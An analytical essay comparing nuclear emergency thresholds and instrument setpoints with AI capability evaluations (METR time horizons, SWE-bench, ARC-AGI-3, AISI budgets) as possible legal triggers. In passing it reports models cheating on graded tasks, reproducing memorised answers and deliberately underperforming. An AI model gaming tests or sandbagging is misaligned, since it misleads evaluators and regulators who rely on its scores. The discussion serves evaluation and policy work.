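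Prairie Island, in Minnesota, also submitted a revised scheme in 2005 and made the same mistake by the same margin, with its monitors for liquid waste and the spent fuel pool vent. At both plants, the people who revised the scheme calculated the thresholds without noticing that the monitors could not show them. At Kewaunee, NRC reviewers evidently missed it too, since the plant put the scheme into use.

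The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness* compares Kewaunee's problem to checking a 55 mph speed limit with a speedometer that stops at 40. This understates the error, which was tenfold or more. An equivalent speed limit would be at least 400 mph.

The problem at Crystal River, in Florida, was harder to see and affected a higher emergency class. A 2010 revision set General Emergency thresholds above the maximum usable range of the monitors for the reactor building and the auxiliary building. The plant's investigation found that the usable range was smaller than the scale suggested. The mid-range instrument stopped responding linearly above two thirds of full scale, and it would have entered an automatic purge mode, which clears the gas from the instrument, before reaching the threshold. Comparing the threshold only with the numbers on the display would not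 have revealed either fault.

The NRC found violations at all three plants. In their own investigations, the plants generally blamed poor control of the calculations and poor training. The NRC noted that the staff responsible did not know how the monitors were designed or how they worked.

### What could calibrate an AI test

A laboratory can measure the same caesium source again and expect the same result after correcting for decay. AI evaluators have nothing comparable to that source or to a container of gas with certified radioactivity. The closest substitute is human performance, which METR's time horizon relies on. But skilled people work at different speeds, so choosing different people would produce a different scale.

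A frozen AI model could do part of what a transfer source does. Evaluators could rerun the test on the same old model every few months. If its score moved by more than chance would explain, something in the harness or the grading must have changed. This check would be cheap and useful, but it would show only whether the test was consistent, not what the score meant, and it would cover only the part of the scale near the old model's level of ability.

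AI evaluations compare least well with nuclear monitors at the upper end of the scale. Plant staff check a containment monitor at a thousandth of its top reading and rely on the higher readings because the manufacturer has tested the same design over the full range. Nobody has done an equivalent test for an AI evaluation. Evaluators could extend a curve fitted to results on short tasks to much longer ones, but they would be assuming that success keeps falling along the same curve. That assumption could be wrong, because long projects may demand abilities that short tasks barely test.

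### Faulty items and full marks

An AI test also depends on sound questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems in which a model changes a program and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed".

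Those 82 problems are about 16% of the 500, so a model that wrote correct code for every problem could still fail many of them and score little above 84%. If a law set its threshold at 90%, that model might never reach it, much as Kewaunee's monitors could never show the Alert value. A weaker model that reproduced the accepted answers from its training data might pass. The share of faulty problems could be higher than 16%, because OpenAI audited only those that were difficult for models.

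Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, and in June 2026 released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Responsible test owners should find and fix errors, and nuclear plants also correct their monitors. But a legal threshold written for the old set of problems would have had to be recalculated for the new one.

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, also shows how quickly a test can run out of range. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the strongest models. This took 14 months, less time than Kewaunee spent with thresholds that its monitors couldn't display.

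Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of this process. Each item adds to a test's validity according to

contribution = weight × φ(item difficulty − model capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when an item is about as difficult as the best AI models can manage, and it falls on either side. As AI models improve, easy items therefore stop contributing to the test's total validity. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable an item has become to developers or AI models, for instance because it appeared in training data. In the mathematical model, the typical random error is inversely proportional to total validity, so a test that loses half its validity has twice the random error. The mathematical model does not specify the exact shape of φ, so it explains why a test loses validity over time but cannot predict when.

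The paper is mainly about ranking the strongest models. A legal trigger only has to show whether a model has passed a threshold, so saturation need not ruin it. The test needs plenty of sound items near the threshold, whatever the best models can do at the time. Once a model has clearly passed the threshold, it doesn't matter that the test can no longer rank its successors. Evaluators could therefore prepare items years in advance, provided they kept them out of training data.

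Preparing harder tests would be expensive. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a test item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer people can write it. The law would also have to change as quickly as the tests do. The NRC endorsed Revision 7 about three years after NEI's draft, and in that time two successive tests as short-lived as FrontierMath Tier 4 could launch and saturate.

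### A threshold of one month

The usable range of METR's task suite is especially important for automated research, because the time horizon is an obvious candidate for a trigger. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, so one extra success changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite, even before considering the confidence interval. It gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR does not appear to have published a suite with a higher ceiling since.

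A result of "at least 16 hours" is the AI equivalent of an off-scale high reading. It would be enough for a trigger set at four hours, but it can't show whether a model has reached a trigger set above 16. Faulty tasks or cheating by the model could also account for part of the reading.

Suppose a law required a declaration when a model could do a task that takes a skilled person a month. A working month is about 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year), or about 10.4 times the 16-hour upper limit of METR's reliable range, so the error would be about as large as the ones at Kewaunee and Prairie Island.

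In one respect, METR's time horizon would be more like Crystal River than Kewaunee. Kewaunee's monitors could not show the threshold value, whereas METR's formula can produce a time horizon of any length. If a model succeeded at every task, moving the curve further up the scale would always improve the fit, so the estimate would have no upper limit. A regulator might therefore see a figure of 170 hours and be unable to tell from the figure alone that the tests contained almost no information about tasks of that length.

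Applying NEI's range rule to the suite gives a threshold between 14.4 and 15.2 hours, which is 90% to 95% of the highest reliable reading, 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview has already passed that threshold. The rule allows this adjustment only when the calculated value is slightly too high. A value above 17.6 hours, or 110% of the highest reliable reading, would justify looking for another indicator, and a month is far above that.

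A legislator might try to bring the trigger back into range by requiring a higher success rate on shorter tasks. If the time-horizon curve had a slope of b = 0.6 (an invented value), a model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 34 hours, which is still too long for the suite, and a 95% horizon of about 5.6 hours, which is well within range. This conversion assumes that the curve keeps its shape well beyond the tasks anyone has tested. Faulty items also matter much more when the required success rate is higher. If 6% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, no model could reach 95% without cheating.

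The other remedy is to write longer tasks and time people doing them. Twenty month-long tasks, each attempted by three skilled people, would take 20 × 3 × 167, or about 10,000 hours. That is five years of full-time work for one person, not counting failed attempts or the time experts spend writing and checking the tasks. A government could afford this, and the 60 attempts could run at the same time. But the work would have to start well before models reached the threshold, and some of the tasks would probably be faulty.

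## Setting a threshold that allows for measurement error

An instrument that can read up to 10% low may show 95 when the true value is already above 100. Engineers who choose the settings for a reactor's automatic shutdown allow for this by placing each setting short of the limit it protects, and they have a standard procedure for calculating the margin.

NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021) endorses a 2018 standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), an engineering association, as one acceptable procedure for determining setpoints. The standard covers safety-related instruments, which a plant relies on to shut down the reactor and keep it safe in the accidents its designers planned for. ISA republished the standard in 2025.

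### From a limit to a trip setting

The plant's safety analysis assumes that automatic protection starts by the time a quantity such as pressure reaches a value called the analytical limit. Engineers must choose a setpoint that starts the protection before the true pressure passes that limit, even when the instrument's reading is inaccurate.

They separate two kinds of error. Random errors can push a reading either way, and independent ones will rarely all reach their worst value in the same direction at once. Engineers therefore usually combine them by root-sum-of-squares, which gives a smaller total than simple addition. A bias always pushes the same way, so they add it in full:

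setpoint = limit − (√(a² + b² + c²) + bias)

Suppose the limit is 100, the random errors are 10%, 8% and 6% of the limit, and the bias is 3%. The random errors combine to √(10² + 8² + 6²), or about 14.1. With the bias, the allowance is 17.1, and the setpoint is about 83. Adding all four errors directly would have given an allowance of 27 and a setpoint of 73.

The smaller allowance depends on the errors being independent. If heat in the room caused both the 10% and the 8% error, the engineers would have to add those two before combining the result with the third. The allowance would rise to about 22, and the setpoint would fall to 78.

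NRC describes a long-running discussion about how to estimate instrument drift between calibrations. A manufacturer might state that an instrument drifts by up to 0.25% of its span every six months, while the plant recalibrates it only every 24 months. If the drift continues in one direction, the total is 1%. If each six-month drift is independent of the last, combining the four by root-sum-of-squares gives 0.5%. The right figure depends on how the instrument behaves over two years, which the specification alone doesn't show.

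Earlier editions of the standard explained how to combine errors but did not specify how large each allowance had to be. The 2018 edition requires the allowance for each independent random error to cover it with 95% probability at 95% confidence. The probability requirement means that the allowance covers at least 95% of the errors the instrument will make. The confidence requirement is needed because engineers know those errors only from a sample, in which the errors may happen to be unusually small. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the allowance on each side is about 3.4 standard deviations with ten measurements, about 2.2 with a hundred, and 1.96 with unlimited data. When there are too few data for a usable estimate, engineers have to choose a value that safely bounds the error and write down their reasons.

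Plants adopted these calculations after trouble with less formal ones. According to the NRC, inadequate allowances for measurement error had caused operational problems and may have let plants run outside the limits in their licences. Some plants that introduced formal calculations found that the results conflicted with the settings in their calibration procedures.

Staff also record the setting they find at each later test. If it lies outside a band fixed in advance, they must immediately evaluate whether the instrument is working as expected. A narrow band is more cautious because it makes a failing instrument easier to detect, whereas the cautious choice for the error allowance is a wide one.

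### Emergency thresholds need less precision

This method applies to safety-related trips. According to NEI, instruments for emergency action levels (EALs) don't have to be safety-related, although some are. A plant therefore doesn't have to do a 95/95 calculation for an effluent monitor just because an EAL depends on it.

Part of the reason may be that the emergency classes are a factor of ten apart in dose. High-range accident monitors are required to be accurate to within a factor of 2. That would be far too inaccurate for a reactor trip, but an error of that size can put a plant at most one class too high or too low. Operators may also be able to use a dose assessment to correct the class within minutes.

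An AI trigger that obliged a company to declare an emergency would be closer to an EAL than to a reactor trip. Rejecting one merely for falling short of the 95/95 criterion would be unfair, because nuclear emergency thresholds don't have to meet it either. The method for setting reactor trips is still useful, because it requires whoever writes the threshold to list the errors, estimate the size of each and decide which are independent.

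### Reading METR's intervals as a margin

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each time horizon. To calculate it, METR randomly samples task families, then tasks within each family, then the model's attempts at each task, with repeats allowed. It fits the curve again to this sample and repeats the process many times. The interval shows roughly how far the estimate might have moved if METR had written a different set of similar tasks.

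In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times on METR's previous, smaller task suite, because METR added tasks, especially long ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate is 16 hours and the interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the upper end is 3.4 times the estimate. The 16-hour estimate is only a lower bound.

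The interval for Opus 4.5 is not much wider than the factor of 2 that the NRC accepts for accident monitors, so width alone is a weak objection to using time horizons as a trigger.

METR's errors are ratios, so the equivalent of subtracting a margin is to divide by it. Suppose that experts decided no model should pass a time horizon of 24 hours without a declaration. With a margin of 2.3, the law would set its trigger at about 10.5 hours, and with a margin of 3.4 at about 7 hours. Time horizons have been growing exponentially, so each margin also corresponds to a length of time:

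lead time = doubling time × log₂(margin)

A margin of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, and a margin of 3.4 is about 1.8. If horizons double every four months, close to METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, a model would typically reach the trigger about 5 or 7 months before one reached the limit. If horizons doubled faster, that lead would be shorter.

| Assumed doubling time | Lead time with the Opus 4.5 margin | Lead time with the Mythos Preview margin |
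|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 3.5 months | 5.2 months |
| 4 months | 4.8 months | 7.1 months |
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | 7.6 months | 11.5 months |

These lead times are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that the trend continues and that the interval has the same proportions at the trigger as at the original estimate. The margin for Mythos Preview is especially doubtful because there is no firm estimate of its horizon to measure from.

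They are also central values. If the true horizon is at the lower end of the interval, the declaration would come much too early. A model measured at 10.5 hours might have a true horizon of 5.6 hours, about 2.1 doublings, or more than eight months, short of the limit.

### Errors that models share

If four independent instruments measure the same pressure, the random error in their average is half that of a single instrument. Testing four AI models on METR's suite wouldn't give the same benefit, because they all attempt the same tasks. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR describes the errors in different models' time horizons as highly correlated for this reason.

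The report describes a review of some of the model's failures, in which METR identified seven problematic tasks. Some had ambiguous instructions, and others assumed tools that the model didn't have. Without those tasks, the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of about 28%. The time horizon of the older GPT-5 rose by about the same proportion. The faulty tasks had made both models look weaker than they were but had barely affected the comparison between them.

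Shared errors matter less if a trigger is relative, such as one that applies when a model's horizon is four times that of a named older model on the same suite. But a regulator would then know only that the new model was much stronger than the old one. If experts had set a limit at a specific number of hours because of what a model could do at that level, the limit would still need the full margin.

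Even in a comparison, the errors don't cancel completely. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old intervals. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so a lead time calculated from the old trend would have been about a quarter too long.

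Under the nuclear method, engineers would treat the effect of faulty tasks as a bias and add it in full. Increasing the Opus 4.5 margin by 28% gives a factor of 2.9, which would lower the trigger from 10.5 hours to about 8.2. This correction is rough because METR looked for faults only in tasks that the model had failed. METR warned that this procedure is itself biased, since it will miss tasks that are too easy.

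### Errors outside the interval

A confidence interval reflects only the sources of error that the calculation varies. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had applied a penalty for steep curves, a common way to stop a model from fitting noise. According to METR (2026), the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's intervals could not have revealed the mistake because every reshuffled estimate used the same penalty, which shifted the whole interval.

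A 20% error equals about six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time. That is small compared with the factors of 42 and 60 at Vogtle, and it would have led to an early declaration instead of a missed one. A margin of 2.3 would have more than covered it. But a model just above a legal trigger in February could have been below it in March without any change in the model or the tasks.

The choice of curve has a larger effect. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be easy for them, and METR's formula can fit these failures only by making the curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and there are few long tasks to constrain it. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by pretending that the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead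 of 12.

That would be awkward in a legal trigger, since improving the model could prevent a declaration. METR's other methods of fitting the curve lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, which makes the strongest models look stronger than they are. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to data with no noise. It considers the results very uncertain, and for leading models it could not rule out a reduction in horizons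 of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

The table applies an invented 10-hour trigger to several of METR's results for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon | Meets a 10-hour trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard analysis after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | Yes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 h | No |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | No |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | No |
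| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | No |

METR found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally left the result within the published interval, and it still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error. The margin in the previous calculation is therefore probably wide enough to cover most of these differences. But a developer facing a costly declaration could reasonably argue for several of the lower figures, so a law would have to fix the method of analysis in advance, as well as the threshold.

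Dropping the public tasks guards against the possibility that a model saw them in training, but nearly all of the difference this made for Opus 4.6 came from RE-Bench, a set of five tasks in AI research and development. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. Someone writing a trigger for automated AI research would have good reason to keep those five tasks, even though so few tasks can move the result by 40%.

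### Choosing 50% or 80%

The required success rate is a choice, not a measurement error, but it can matter more than the statistical margin. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. If both horizons double every four months, a 10-hour trigger at 80% success would be reached about 13 months later than one at 50%.

Noise in the task lengths and the shallow curves also tend to overstate the 50% horizon of the strongest models and understate their 80% horizon. Some of METR's alternative curves doubled the 80% horizon. A legislator who chose the 80% horizon to be sure that a model was capable would therefore probably be understating what the model can do, and would need a larger margin against a late declaration.

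A still higher success rate would make more sense for work that nobody checks. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

A model's success rate can differ greatly between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that it has an even chance at each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model that averages 50% could therefore succeed every time at the particular tasks that a regulator was worried about.

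### Whether graders agree

METR scores most of its tasks automatically, but a model can sometimes pass the test by cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers then decide which ones to mark as failures. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes when cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes, or 42% longer, when it counted as success.

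Reviewers may disagree about what counts as cheating, and the percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of attempts and agree on 90% of them. If they had graded at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A chance-corrected score measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

agreement beyond chance = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

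A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.80 when evaluation scores decide whether a company may release a system or has complied with a rule. To reach 0.80, the two graders in the example would have to agree on about 96% of attempts.

Few evaluators could show that they meet this standard. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban picked the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field, and the survey is a single-author preprint. Caban and three language models also disagreed when they each judged whether the papers had used a suitable measure of agreement. Depending on the judge, 61% to 84% of the papers had not.

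Automatic scoring avoids disagreement between graders because a program applies the same rule every time, but a faulty rule will then produce the same error every time, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did. The rule can also be too narrow. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when graders assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A model's time horizon could therefore be too high as a measure of useful work even if every automatic score were correct.

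### The cost of a wide margin

With so many possible errors, a cautious regulator might lower the trigger until it was sure to be reached before the limit. This is often reasonable for a reactor trip, because an unnecessary shutdown interrupts electricity generation and puts some strain on the plant but doesn't force anyone to leave their home.

Emergency declarations are different because NEI also has to weigh the harm of a needless evacuation. Revision 7 avoids some unnecessary declarations at the lowest class too. For example, a plant in cold shutdown no longer has to declare an Unusual Event when it loses all but one of its power sources for 15 minutes. NEI considered the safety risk too low to require one, since a cold plant has a large volume of water available.

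The harm from an early AI declaration would depend on what the law required next. A declaration five months early would do relatively little harm if the company only had to notify a regulator and admit outside reviewers. If the company had to stop training, it could delay useful systems and give competitors elsewhere time to catch up. Developers and officials might also start to ignore declarations that led to nothing, especially as each further test adds another chance of a false alarm.

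A wide margin could also make the trigger useless as a signal. The 7-hour trigger in the earlier example is below the standard estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. A law that adopted this trigger in late 2026 would, as soon as it took effect, require declarations for models that companies had been selling for months.

The setpoint standard allows engineers to use a less rigorous method where a setting matters less for safety. An AI law could similarly accept a wide margin, and more false alarms, for a declaration that only starts an outside review, but require better measurements before a score could oblige a company to stop training.

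## How far the result depends on the tester

Two operators who look at the same effluent monitor see the same number. Engineers set the detector's position, the flow of gas past it and the conversion from counts to concentration when they installed and calibrated it. The operator on shift only has to check that the monitor works and compare the reading with a listed value. NEI also wants different plants using its guidance to classify similar events in the same way.

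An AI test score depends much more on who runs the test, because the tester builds part of the instrument.

### Nuclear readings that depend on staff

Checking some emergency thresholds also takes more than reading a display. NEI's examples are dose assessments, chemistry samples and calculations of the reactor's coolant leak rate. To project a dose, staff enter the weather and the size of the release into a model, and a wrong input gives a wrong dose. A survey team has to find the plume and judge whether the radiation will last an hour. A chemistry result depends on where and when someone drew the sample.

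NEI limits how much a reading depends on who takes it by specifying the method. For example, field teams must measure the dose rate with the survey meter's window closed, which keeps out beta radiation. Otherwise two teams at the same spot could report different dose rates. Draft G also tells plants to have a backup for their dose projections, such as a second computer or a manual calculation.

Two plants could still project different doses from the same release, because plants calculate offsite dose at different distances from it and some states use a child's thyroid dose where others use an adult's. The 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency is also looser, because it starts only when the analysis results are available. The NRC expects plants to keep people on shift who can finish the analysis in a reasonable time.

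NEI's generic EALs exclude perimeter monitors and real-time dose projection systems, which calculate offsite dose from live data. Many plants have no real-time dose projection system, and those that do may not have it covered by their Technical Specifications, the operating limits attached to a plant's licence. A plant can ask the NRC to approve the use of either kind of measurement as a special case.

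Both would give operators useful information about the dose to the public. NEI objects that a generic threshold needs an instrument that most plants have and keep to a known standard. By the same reasoning, an AI test that only one company could run, in a harness it could change at will, might be acceptable as a special case but would be a poor basis for a general rule.

### What an AI tester chooses

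Before a test starts, the tester has to write the model's instructions and decide which tools it may use, such as a program for running code. The harness, which is the software that runs the model during the test, determines what the model remembers from one step to the next. The tester also sets a budget, usually in money, time or tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). A tester with enough access can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, either on similar tasks or not to refuse them.

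The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Which figure is more relevant depends on the task. For breaking into a computer it is the 65%, because the attacker can see when an attempt has worked and needs only one success. Extra attempts help little when the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the 10% is more relevant there.

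A genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different instructions, better tools or a larger budget. Evaluators therefore treat a score as a lower bound on ability. Cheating, memorised answers and faulty grading can still make a score too high, and a model can lower its score by deliberately underperforming. But a tester who does a poor job will usually get a score that is too low. If a legal trigger relied on that score, the error would delay the declaration or prevent it.

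### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for the same model under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

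| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

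If a law had set a trigger at a score of 80%, Astra would have stayed below it at every setting in the Standard harness and exceeded it at every setting in the other harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, so a tester couldn't justify the lower scores as what a user with less money would get.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting retains reasoning and the other condenses conversations. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than an official score suggests, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

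People soon compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in the outlet's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one. Astra scored about 13 times as much as Sol in that comparison, but only 8 times as much when both used the Standard harness.

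ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard harness scores compare models under the same conditions, while the other scores show what a model can do with its provider's own features. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities would probably care more about what a model can do with those features, since customers and the developer's own researchers can use them. But if each company supplies its own adapter, a difference between two companies' scores may come from the adapters.

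### Larger budgets

The most systematic evidence on token budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks. On the main benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten separate times. A run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, which is ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a run became too long for the model to process at once, the harness summarised the earlier work. The model could submit up to 999 answers.

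Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. On HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. This feedback helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Real users often can't provide that feedback, so a test with generous conditions may show what a model could do in principle but not what most people would get from it.

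The token budget has a particularly large effect on time horizons. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the strongest models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. This is a factor of 7, while the upper ends of METR's confidence intervals are 2.3 and 3.4 times its estimates. The factor of 7 doesn't apply directly to METR's results, because METR uses different tasks and a different success rate. But a statistical interval calculated at a single budget can't show how much the result would change at another budget.

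The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower budget. A trend 60% steeper would shorten that to about 2.9 months, and a trigger with a margin of 2.3 would then give about three and a half months' warning instead of more than five and a half.

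A fixed budget has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens, so the limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the cheapest successful run at each task with the time the task takes a skilled person, and found roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the same relationship held for a task of one working month, or 167 hours, a model would need at least 130 to 250 million tokens. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the length of a single exercise, but it suggests that testing for a trigger set at one month would require a much larger budget as well as longer tasks.

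AISI reported in March 2026 that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which would be a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If a law were triggered at a 20% success rate, this model would cross that line at about 14 million tokens, so two careful testers with budgets of 10 and 20 million would reach opposite conclusions.

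Cost isn't a good reason to keep a single run short. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, although the total adds up over many tasks and repeated runs. There is also no obvious point at which to stop. When AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, performance was still rising at the test's limit of 100 million tokens.

### Two solutions or five

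Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides a smaller but clearer example from mathematics. It describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved when Epoch chose them in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

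GPT-6 Astra solved two problems under these rules, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent setups. Astra solved three more problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Solved in the official run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
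| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

Every success on the last three problems cost more than $300, so the official budget would have stopped these attempts before they succeeded. Luck also mattered, since Astra failed at each of these problems at least once. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about 11 times as much as the official run, and Epoch doesn't count the extra solutions towards the model's score. Because Epoch changed several conditions at once, the results can't show how much each change contributed.

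The requirement to write proofs in Lean probably lowers scores too. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could therefore find a proof and still fail the test.

More elaborate elicitation doesn't always help. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an agent that can delegate work to copies of itself and search a library of mathematics papers. On a related set of open problems, neither feature had affected accuracy compared with a basic agent. A regulator therefore couldn't correct every score by the same factor. None of the experiments by ARC Prize, AISI or Epoch measured the effect of fine-tuning, so even their highest scores may understate what the models can do.

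### What published results leave out

A reader can allow for these choices only if the tester reports them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Among papers whose main model had one, only 21.2% of the full texts (111 of 524) and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether it was on. The date of the test appeared in 18.4% of the full texts.

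The missing details can determine the result. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, changing only the reasoning effort moved Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7%. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested.

The audit used a language model to extract information from the papers, and the researchers could obtain the full text of only about a quarter of them. The audit covered academic work, so its figures don't describe how AI companies or government institutes report their tests. But they do show that a regulator couldn't safely use a capability figure from the research literature in a trigger.

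### Freezing the harness and budget

The simplest remedy is that the rule should specify one harness and one budget, just as NEI specifies how to hold a survey meter. Adamczewski and Bloom make a good case for this in mathematics. Companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely the ones they fail, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". If the test is fixed and published, anyone can count the failures and compare models.

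The disadvantage of a frozen test is that it falls behind what people can achieve. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, compared with two in the official runs. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) explains that OpenAI used an unreleased model, so better elicitation accounts for an unknown part of the difference. But anyone who relied on the official scores would have missed most of what AI had done with these problems.

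The result also depends on the unit of the budget. Epoch calculates each model's spending at its developer's standard prices. If a developer halved its price, the same model could do twice as much work for $300 and might score higher. A budget in tokens avoids this problem but doesn't account for some models doing more with each token.

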